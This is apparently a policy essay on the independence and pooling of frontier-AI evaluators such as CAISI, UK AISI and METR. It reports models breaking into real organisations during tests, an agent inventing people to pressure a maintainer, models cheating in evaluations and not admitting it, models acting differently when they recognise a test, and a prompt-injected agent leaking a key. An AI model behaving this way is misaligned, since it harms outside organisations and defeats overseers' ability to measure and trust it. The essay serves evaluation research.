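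CAISI found another fault in its own use of the benchmark. It had given agents internet access so they could install software, and some looked up newer versions of the code that already contained the fix. Other evaluators who allowed internet access for the same reason would have had inflated scores too.

Keeping a test private prevents leaks but makes errors harder to find. Epoch AI has kept most of FrontierMath, its set of very hard math problems, private. In June 2026 it released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. When an answer key is wrong, a model that finds the right answer loses the point, while a weak model that would have failed anyway is unaffected. Wrong answer keys therefore tend to hide progress by the strongest models, and everyone who quotes the scores repeats the error.

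*Every benchmark is broken* recommends using AI to audit benchmarks and releasing small corrected versions, so that evaluators need to rerun only the tasks that changed. This would help with errors an auditor can recognise. For questions where a mistake could be dangerous, having two evaluators each write their own tests is still a better safeguard, because they are unlikely to write the same wrong answer.

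### Graders that are themselves language models

Evaluators use language models to mark open-ended answers, look for cheating and review transcripts that are too long for staff to read. There is now fairly strong evidence that different models tend to make the same mistakes, so two evaluators may miss the same errors even if they use different models as graders.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using 349 models from one public leaderboard and 71 from another. Models agreed substantially on their errors, and more accurate models agreed more. Some of this agreement has an obvious cause, such as two models belonging to the same family. But a model from Google and one from Writer, a smaller company, gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, and the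 researchers knew of no public link between them. Using graders from two different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ.

Earlier models also made the same mistakes as one another. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 questions with ten possible answers each. All 37 got 160 of the questions wrong. On one question all of them chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did. If they had guessed at random, only about 23% would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. A few of these questions may have had a wrong answer key, in which case the models agreed because they were right. An evaluator who sees only the scores can't tell a shared mistake from a wrong answer key.

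*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested whether a vote among models corrects shared mistakes. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. If each model had been right 80% of the time and their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right more than 99% of the time.

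Graders may also favour models like themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable. They studied the scoring of answers, but their result is also a reason for caution when a model reads transcripts of its own behaviour, as GPT-5.6 Sol did for METR and Redwood Research.

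CAISI has several models review each transcript, asks each for a confidence score from 1 to 10, and averages the scores. Averaging reduces the effect of one reviewer's quirks, but if every reviewer overlooks the same trick, the average will be low and CAISI will miss it.

Evaluators who share a harness may also share its scoring conventions. AISI's *Scoring Policy* treats a grader model as part of the measuring instrument, which may fail to produce a result. Evaluators can count such a case as a wrong answer or exclude it from the total, and the choice changes the score. Those who follow the same policy will make the same choice.

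The most reliable remedy is to avoid AI graders where a program can check the result, as with a hidden flag or a set of software tests. Where that is impossible, people can mark a random sample of the answers. Marking only the answers the graders disagree on would miss errors caused by a shared misconception, because the graders will agree on those.

### The same limit on computing

An agent works on a task until it succeeds, gives up or uses up its token budget. Evaluators set that budget to keep tests affordable and comparable. Until late 2025 its size seldom mattered, because models usually got stuck well before they ran out of tokens.

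UK AISI then worked on the question with Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv. Each ran some of its own private hacking tasks with much larger token limits than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same amount, and models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million.

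UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how a model's token budget affects the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. For the best models at hacking, that length was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, no model finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

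A token budget that is too small nearly always makes a model look weaker than it is. Ten institutes that all stopped at 2.5 million tokens could therefore get closely matching results that were all too low by a factor of seven, and their agreement would look like strong evidence.

Token budgets are also hard to compare. CAISI allowed GLM-5.2 one million tokens on its hacking challenges, and UK AISI's limit on short tasks is 2.5 million, but CAISI's limit may be looser because it counts weighted tokens. A token that the model writes counts in full, a new token that it reads counts for 23%, and every token that it reads or rereads adds another 2%. An agent rereads its own history at every step, so most of its tokens count for only 2%. If it read 20 million tokens in total, one million of them new, and wrote 350,000, its weighted total would be 980,000, which is within CAISI's limit.

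Extra computing doesn't help on every kind of test. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, all the models UK AISI ran levelled off within the usual budget, and METR's results suggest that the gains may not extend to all software tasks. Extra computing helps most when the agent can check its own work, for example by running the attack it has just written.

UK AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets and checks whether the success rate has stopped rising. If it is still rising at the largest budget, the score is a lower bound. Evaluators without the resources to do this could at least choose different limits from one another, so that a gap between their scores would reveal the problem.

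### One contractor, four developers

Irregular also runs test environments for several developers. In 2026 four of them disclosed that their models had attacked real organisations during its tests:

| Developer | Made public | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three models broke into three organisations |
| OpenAI | 4 August | A model exploited a real website and used credentials it found to operate the site |
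| Meta | Early August | A model broke into one company |
| Google | 18 September | Gemini broke into three companies in May |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that all three incidents happened in Irregular's environment. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. They did have access, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. One fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. When a model couldn't reach the simulated target, it found the real website and attacked that.

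OpenAI (2026) describes the same accidental match between an invented company name and an existing domain, as does Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* for one of Google's cases. CTech reports that Irregular's engineers invented the company name for a scenario about a malicious employee and, through human error, missed the match. For Meta, EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) cites an Irregular spokesperson, who traced the breach to the same environment fault that Anthropic had disclosed a week before.

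Irregular's account of how far the fault reached is hard to reconcile with its customers' accounts. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the incidents to a single evaluation scenario and rejects the idea that they were materially separate. Anthropic wrote that its three incidents involved three different scenarios. In a scenario other than the one Irregular described, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and the package ran on 15 real systems. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Irregular also wrote that it had waited until all the relevant customers had commented publicly, but Google's confirmation came later. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest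 AI lab with a security testing mishap*, described Google as one of the few labs that had not disclosed a lapse until then.

These were failures to contain a model, and none of the developers has said that they led to a wrong score. Several customers relied on one firm's environment, but that did not lead to early detection. Anthropic's first incident dates from April, yet neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection until late July, when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. Once it looked, Anthropic found all three incidents in about a day. The same fault could easily have affected scores, because a model with internet access can look up solutions, and a model that can't reach its target may fail for reasons unrelated to its skill.

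UK AISI had its own incident that week, with a different cause. It had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools, and models from OpenAI and another lab went beyond the simulated network in 19 recorded events. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

A government that wants a second opinion should know whether both evaluations used the same test environment. Evaluators and developers could make that possible by naming the contractor behind each test. A contractor's customer can also check the environment directly, for instance by trying to reach an outside address from inside it before the first run.

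### The model itself

Evaluators can write their own software, tests and graders and hire different contractors, but they all test the same model. If its behavior misleads each of them in the same way, they will all make the same mistake.

One such habit is cheating, which UK AISI defines as taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach the goal by a shortcut. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked in its hacking tests tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't targets, and probed the test software for the answer. The institute treats its rates as lower bounds because the language model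 it used to detect cheating may have missed some.

Evaluators can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated. Models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand, and to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated undetected in its published results. An evaluator with a four-day testing window may not have enough time for this.

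When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it got three incompatible estimates of the model's ability and did not consider them robust. UK AISI cites this test as one that cheating significantly affected. Suppose that in 100 runs a model succeeds honestly in 40, fails honestly in 45 and captures the flag by cheating in 15. Its success rate is 40% if the evaluator counts the cheating runs as failures, 55% if it counts them as successes and 47% if it throws them out. Two evaluators who choose the same rule would agree on a number, but their agreement would not be evidence that the rule is right.

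Models' ability to recognise tests is probably the more serious problem. In April 2026 UK AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can tell it is inside a testing institute can presumably also tell that it is being tested. A common harness might make this easier, since every evaluator who uses it leaves similar traces.

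The Irregular incidents show that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it believes its surroundings are real. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the system date was 2026, and went ahead. An internal Anthropic research model stopped its attack after working out that its target was real, but Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognising the same thing. Anthropic warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison, but a test that a model believes is simulated may be a poor guide to how it behaves when it believes its surroundings are real.

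More evaluators don't help with this because they all observe the model's behaviour in tests. Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 10% of real jobs but in only 1% of the runs it recognises as tests. An evaluator with 200 runs would see about two shortcuts. Five evaluators with 200 runs each would see about ten in 1,000 runs, and would be more confident that the true rate is 1%. The extra runs reduce the random error but not the bias. For this kind of danger, $\rho$ is close to 1 however independently the evaluators work.

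A different kind of evidence would be more useful than a sixth evaluator. Logs of what a model does in ordinary use, methods that examine its internal workings, and tests that closely resemble real jobs could reveal a gap that standard tests can't. Most of these require the developer's cooperation.

### Hearing the other answer first

Suppose an institute tests a model, gets a low score and then learns that a respected partner got a high one. Its staff will look for a bug, rewrite the prompts and test again. They would probably have stopped testing if the scores had matched. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but the institute's score will tend to drift towards its partner's.

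Physics offers a well-documented parallel. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, compared old measurements of physical constants with the values scientists later accepted, and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. In 1941, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, with an uncertainty of 4. The modern value is about 299,792, so his error was roughly four times his stated uncertainty. Several laboratories had published results close to his figure in the preceding years, which made it look secure.

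Anchoring on earlier results is a plausible explanation, but the historical record isn't enough to separate it from other causes. Several of those laboratories also used the same kind of electro-optical shutter to time the light, so the shutter may have caused part of the error.

AI evaluators have more room to anchor than physicists did, because they can always try another prompt or tool to elicit a model's abilities, and knowing what someone else found is one way to decide when to stop. Even CAISI's check on its set-up allows anchoring. If its score on GPQA-Diamond differs from the developer's, CAISI has a reason to look for a mistake, but if the scores match, it has a reason to move on. This is a good way to catch a badly installed model, but it also means that CAISI's score on that test is not fully independent of the developer's.

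The obvious remedy is for each evaluator to write down and date its result before it sees anyone else's. Evaluators can then compare results and correct real errors, as long as they publish the original figure next to the revised one. For GLM-5.2, dated records would have shown whether CAISI and UK AISI reached their four-month estimates separately.

### Measuring the correlation

No one appears to have published an estimate of $\rho$ for AI evaluators. Comparing their reports on real models won't provide one, because anything that all the evaluators miss is absent from every report.

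Planting flaws would get around this. An organiser could train a set of models to have a hidden ability or a hidden bad habit, and ask two teams to examine them separately under their usual time limits. The organiser knows the truth, so it can count what each team missed. Suppose the result for 40 planted flaws is this:

| | Team B finds it | Team B misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Team A finds it | 26 | 4 |
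| Team A misses it | 4 | 6 |

Each team misses 10 of the 40, or 25%. Independent teams would both miss about 2.5 flaws on average, and these teams both missed 6. The formula for a double miss gives

$$\rho = \frac{0.15 - 0.25^2}{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.47$$

Forty flaws are enough for only a rough answer, because two independent teams would often show a correlation as high as 0.2 or as low as −0.2 by chance.

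The choice of flaws also affects the result. Eckhardt and Lee's model implies that a mix of very easy and very hard flaws will produce a higher correlation than a set of equally difficult ones. An organiser can plant only flaws that somebody has thought of, so the exercise would provide little evidence about dangers that no one has imagined.

A method that takes fewer resources comes from biologists, who estimate the size of an animal population by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching some again. If one team finds 30 real weaknesses in a model, another finds 20, and 15 are on both lists, the estimated total is $30 \times 20 / 15 = 40$. This assumes that the teams search independently. If they tend to find the same weaknesses, the overlap grows and the estimate comes out too low. The method can't measure correlation by itself, because a large overlap could mean either that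 the teams think alike or that there is little left to find.

The closest thing to a planted-flaw study with several teams is Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it without telling them what it was. Three teams succeeded. The fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data, which probably explains its failure better than a difference in skill. Because the study planted only one flaw, it can't show how strongly the teams' errors correlate.

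UK AISI has run a similar game to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. In a version for several institutes, they would need to examine the same doctored models without conferring and let the organiser publish who missed what. Members of the International Network have already run the same tests from a common starting point, so the network could probably organise this without building much that is new, but its members may be reluctant to have their misses published.

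## What pooling saves: staff, model access, computing and security

Every additional evaluator has to pay for secure computers, agreements with developers, a set of tests and people who can write them before it tests anything. Other costs grow with each run, mainly computing and the time staff spend reading what the model did. Two separate teams pay the fixed costs twice, which leaves each with less to spend on testing. In the earlier example of a divided budget, two small teams beat one pooled team only if each could do at least about 39% as much testing as the pooled team, so high fixed costs can make pooling the better choice.

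### Budgets

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. That would put UK AISI's budget at roughly $80 million. CAISI has received the same amount for three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June 2026 would raise it to $20 million. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that figure in committee but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need.

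METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. That equals seven years of CAISI's budget, although donors may pay it over several years. Nine months earlier, METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of the organisation's three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026.

A narrow evaluator costs much less. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, lists $500,000 for a team at the nonprofit FAR.AI that is developing manipulation tests for the EU AI Office, and $200,000 for Apart Research, which runs a six-month task force on the same subject. Together, the two sums equal 7% of CAISI's annual budget.

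The partner with fewer resources saves the most from pooling. In the assessment of Kimi K3, CAISI could report results from a 32-step simulated network that UK AISI had already built. Building its own would have taken a lot of scarce staff time. However, CAISI then depends on a test it did not write.

### Running a test again is cheap

In July 2026, UK AISI published some prices with its comparison of open and closed models. The table gives the cost of one attempt at that simulated network with 100 million tokens, and the average cost of a task. The average includes only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so it can be compared only within a pair.

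| Pair | Model | One 100-million-token run | One task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| A | GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| B | Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| B | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

These are the developers' advertised prices. UK AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so its own bills may have differed.

Ten attempts at the network with Opus 4.6 would cost $850. If the 70 short tasks cost $15 each, the set would cost about $1,050. Tasks that a model fails probably cost more, since the agent often continues until it runs out of tokens, but even at five times the price the set would cost a little over $5,000. A limit of 50 million tokens per task, which UK AISI also uses, could raise the cost to tens of thousands of dollars, and newer models may be more expensive. The total would still be less than 1% of CAISI's annual budget.

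Developers often cover part of the cost of model access and computing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given METR access and tokens. Where evaluators pay for themselves, computing still seems to be a small expense. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $600,000 for computing in July 2026 and $22.7 million in general support in October, though Epoch can also spend general support on computing.

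Writing the tests takes far more work. UK AISI said in 2024 that its test suites had taken thousands of hours to build. If that means 5,000 hours, it's nearly three years of work for one person, and the institute has to keep adding harder tasks as models improve. A second institute that writes its own tests has to repeat this work, but its result is worth having because the tests are its own.

Reading transcripts takes more work as the number of runs grows. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, and would miss a huge mistake it made along the way. UK AISI has published two tools that reduce this work, and any evaluator can use them without sharing results. Transect helps staff follow what an agent did and check their interpretation against the transcript. Optstop stops a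 test once the estimate is precise enough and uses the remaining runs where uncertainty is still high.

Trials with people are the main kind of evaluation that is expensive to repeat. If one institute pays 200 volunteers to try a laboratory task with a model's help, a second institute repeating the trial has to recruit and pay another 200.

### People and knowledge that money buys slowly

Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science and technology official, told the House science committee in July 2026 that people with the skills to test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted CAISI to bring them in for "tours of duty". CAISI has also had trouble keeping directors. The Associated Press reports that the government fired a new director within days of hiring him in April, and that his replacement resigned after a few months.

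METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in September 2026 that the nonprofit was struggling to hire researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR's main worry was that the number of people able to evaluate frontier models independently was growing too slowly.

The British institute is a partial counterexample. It took on 23 researchers between October 2023 and early February 2024, and its technical team had passed 30 by May 2024. That is the most recent staff figure in UK AISI's list of published updates. So a new government body can hire quickly, at least when few others are competing for the same people. But hiring someone away from METR doesn't add to the world's supply of evaluators, while training newcomers does. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes hiring from leading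 doctoral programmes and moving infrastructure contractors into permanent jobs.

Specialists in biology and hacking are the hardest staff to find for several teams at once. A biology test needs someone who can tell a dangerous laboratory instruction from one that only sounds dangerous. If a pooled team needs two such people, three separate teams need six, and one country may not have that many.

Classified knowledge is scarcer still. UK AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to build national security information into their tests. Suppose an intelligence service knows which step of a weapons programme usually stops amateur groups. A test of that step could be more informative than hundreds of general chemistry questions, but only staff with security clearance could write it. A nonprofit working from public sources might never learn that its own test had missed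 that step.

Governments can share staff and still assess models separately. The agreement that the British and American institutes signed in April 2024 covered joint tests, shared model access and transfers of expert staff. An American virologist could spend a month in London helping to write a British test, and the two institutes could still publish separately.

### What developers grant, and for how long

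Evaluators can't buy more time with an unreleased model than the developer offers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed what developers and evaluators had published about the length of access. Outside evaluators got one week with Claude Sonnet 4, and UK AISI and Apollo Research got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and no developer appeared to have given outsiders more than that. SecureBio got four days with GPT-6 Astra later in 2026, which suggests that access periods are still short.

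With three weeks or less, evaluators can run the tests they already have and find obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design a new test, build special software around the model or rerun tests that failed for technical reasons. These limits affect a joint team as much as a separate one.

Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before:

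| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask questions and read answers and reasoning, use versions without refusals, switch filters off | Outline of the training data, system prompt, list of safeguards and how well they work, broad statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| 2 | Train the model further on their own data, see the probabilities it gives to each word | Detailed methods behind its internal tests | At least 20 business days |
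| 3 | Inspect and change its internal workings | Full internal test reports, detailed contents of the training data | More than 20 business days |

By this scheme, a week of access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too short to meet even the lowest level. They think developers could offer the second level today at little security risk. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried the third level on a closed model. The survey relies on public documents, so it may understate some evaluators' access.

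Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. An evaluator who can ask the question only 100 times gets an estimate with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. An evaluator who can see the probability the model gives to each answer can read off the 30% from a single query. This doesn't work for a long hacking task, where success depends on thousands of steps.

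Government institutes have had some of the best access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters and details of their design and known weaknesses. Access for nonprofits has since improved. In early 2026 METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and internal tools. Working on Anthropic's equipment probably saves METR some of the cost of securing its own, but it also keeps six scarce staff at one developer.

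Developers have security and staffing reasons to limit the number of outside evaluators. A malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without refusals to mount a cyberattack, and an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Developer staff also have to set up each outside team's access, oversee the team and answer its questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard terms to shorten negotiations and appointing a single liaison inside the developer.

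Shared access does produce savings, but they are smaller than they look. Two institutes can test a model in the same week without delaying each other, as long as the developer has the capacity to serve both. That isn't guaranteed, since METR (2026) says that its large tests of unreleased models routinely produce rate-limit errors, although many of these are spurious. Testing at the same time also makes scores easier to compare, because a developer may keep changing the model while outsiders test it. If one evaluator tests in the first week of a month and another in the third, a gap between their scores may come from changes to the model.

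### Theft and accidents

METR had two security incidents in 2026. In March, a researcher without access to sensitive material left an application exposed to the public internet for several days. An attacker got an agent running there to reveal a key for METR's account with a model developer, and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks. The models were public, and the developer had given METR the credits for free. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use so many tokens.

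The attack in May was more worrying. Hackers, possibly seeking access to frontier models, probed METR's public systems and tried to phish its staff. At about the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database containing some sensitive model outputs. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR believes the attackers never used it. METR has since hired a security lead, bought more outside help and moved its public applications to separate systems. It also planned to hire a full-time security engineer. A much smaller evaluator holding the same secrets would need most of these protections too.

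An extra site adds less risk if it holds only a key to a model on the developer's servers than if it holds a copy of the weights. A thief can use a stolen key until someone revokes it, but can keep stolen weights for good. Most outside evaluators of closed models connect remotely, so adding a site mainly adds keys, transcripts and confidential information that someone could steal.

The risk of a leak still grows with the number of sites. Suppose each site has a 2% chance per year of leaking access to an unreleased model. The chance of at least one leak is then about 9.6% with five sites, compared with 2% for a single site, or less if that site spends some of the savings on security. Because a thief needs to breach only the weakest site, a government that wants several evaluators has a good reason to set minimum security standards for all of them.

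In July 2026, UK AISI accidentally let agents with internet access go beyond a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing two such networks by running a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It had switched off the developers' filters, as is common when testing the limits of a model's abilities. Agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 runs, nine of the 43 with Claude Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm.

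UK AISI gave several reasons. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to solve within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The institute had no system designed to monitor the runs as they happened. It also admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and had been slow to reconsider as models improved.

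According to the report, staff now have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and the institute is adding finer network controls to its simulated networks. It is also introducing checks that each task can be solved in the intended way, and live monitoring that can block an action during a run. In October the institute published an update on the security changes it had made and the work still to do.

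Unlike the risk of theft, which depends mostly on the number of sites, the risk of an accident like this one depends mostly on the number of runs. A second institute that repeated those 122 runs under the same conditions could have expected about ten more runs in which agents attacked outsiders. Avoiding repetition of tests this dangerous therefore improves safety as well as saving resources.

But if governments relied on one site, a problem there could stop testing of unreleased models until the site reopened. When UK AISI found the problem, it stopped all related evaluations and cut off staff access to its most capable models. When METR learned in May that hackers were targeting it, it turned off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data.

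### Which savings need a joint verdict

Suppose a government has 100 weeks of staff time to test one model. A single pooled team would need 25 of those weeks for fixed setup work: 15 for agreements and secure systems, and 10 for learning how the model behaves and preparing the team's own tests. The table compares that team with two smaller ones, under the earlier assumptions that each team has a 10% blind spot, that the blind spots are independent, and that an alarm from either team stops the release.

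| Arrangement | Weeks left for testing | Chance that the danger goes undetected |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled team | 75 | 0.145 |
| Two teams that share nothing | 25 each | 0.186 |
| Two teams that share agreements and secure systems | 32.5 each | 0.120 |

Two teams that share nothing do worse than the pooled team because they pay for everything twice. If they share only the agreements and secure systems, they do better, and neither has to see the other's tests or results. In this example, two fully separate teams beat the pooled one only if fixed costs are below about 18% of the total budget.

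The numbers are invented, and the advantage disappears if sharing gives both teams the same blind spot. The chance of missing the danger then rises to 0.167, higher than with pooling. Sharing a set of tests could easily have that effect, while sharing a contract or secure building is unlikely to.

Sharing software is a middle option. METR has published Hawk, its platform for running large numbers of tests in the cloud, and at least one government unit uses it. UK AISI opened up more of its own engineering tools in June 2026. A small evaluator that uses shared tools saves months of work and can still publish whatever it likes, but it inherits any faults in them.

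Small outside teams can also find problems that larger institutions have missed. FAR.AI tested whether models would try to persuade users to accept harmful ideas. Google's Gemini refused to endorse mass violence when asked directly, but would manipulate users into endorsing it. Founders Pledge reports that Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI had strong reason to check that system itself, so finding new weaknesses in about six person-weeks suggests that a second evaluation can be useful and take little staff time once the evaluator has access.

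A joint verdict saves relatively little money beyond what evaluators can save by sharing access, secure systems, tools and staff. It avoids repeating the runs, which are usually cheap, and the analysis, where a second team is most likely to notice a mistake. It also saves officials time because they read only one finding.

Pooling test runs makes most sense for tests that are dangerous to repeat or need many volunteers. Even then, one institute could run the test and give the others the full transcripts or trial data, and each could reach its own verdict by reading them.

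## Who appoints, pays and can silence an evaluator

An accurate test doesn't protect people if its findings never reach those who need them. Every evaluator depends on someone to appoint its leaders, pay its staff and give it the model, and any of these people may be able to delay a finding, soften it or keep it private. The government holds most of that power over a government institute, while nonprofits and contractors depend more on the developer whose model they test. Both kinds came under strain in 2026, and CAISI's troubles are better documented.

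### CAISI in 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026. The White House removed him four days later, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites the Washington Post's explanation that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic. A developer's former staff might go easy on their old employer, which is a reasonable argument for keeping them out of the job. But such a rule would also exclude people who know a lot about frontier models, such as CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

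Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over the same month. Around then, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre, CNA later reported.

In May CAISI announced its newest testing agreements and then removed the announcement on White House instructions, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report from June. The report also says that President Trump signed an executive order on AI testing on 2 June, and that within about a week Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect.

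Chris Fall resigned as CAISI director in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood his appointment to be temporary (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director and still held both jobs in November.

The centre got its third name in the autumn, after Trump's order on "Super Intelligence". On 12 October CNA, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. The two stories may describe the same arrangement. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which carried the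 second story, calls the centre an independent division of the Commerce Department, but the White House still removed its director and halted its reports.

### When the reports stopped

Accounts of the publication halt conflict on when Congress began asking about it. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped making its research public and that in August Congress had begun to ask why. But Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), which responds to reports of the June instruction, is dated 30 June.

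Yet CAISI published two assessments in July, one of GLM-5.2, which it completed on 8 July, and one of Kimi K3, which it published jointly with UK AISI on 23 July. The June instruction must have allowed exceptions or ended within weeks. Both assessments were of Chinese models, which the administration had more reason to discuss openly than American ones. In his letter, Budd, a Republican, had praised CAISI's public work on Chinese models.

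The July reports may also have been less complete than earlier ones. On 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick, citing reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026), although the administration had instructed it in the AI Action Plan to study both and publish as appropriate. Someone who read only the newer reports could easily have missed the omission.

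NIST's news list supports a later date for the full stop. In mid-November, the newest model assessment on the list was the one of Kimi K3, but the list also included new guidance from CAISI on preparing for incidents during training and testing. Officials probably restricted CAISI's model assessments in June, allowed two about Chinese models in July, and released none in the nearly four months that followed. The Associated Press's wording is right about assessments but too broad to describe all of the centre's work.

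Transformer reported in July that CAISI was still testing frontier models internally. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the centre has found nothing alarming since then or has findings it is not allowed to release.

The problem also predates this administration. In October 2024, NIST and the company Humane Intelligence had about 40 researchers attack several AI systems for two days, and they found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. NIST never published the report. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* cites people familiar with the matter who said NIST held the findings back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too. If this account is right, officials withheld the report without any order from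 the new government, and having a private partner didn't prevent that.

### What closeness to the White House could buy

The Associated Press noted that some people think reporting to the White House could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. This is a serious argument, because CAISI's independence before the move made it easy to ignore. According to Transformer, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but the results had little influence on the decision. Neither federal agencies nor developers have a legal duty to listen to it.

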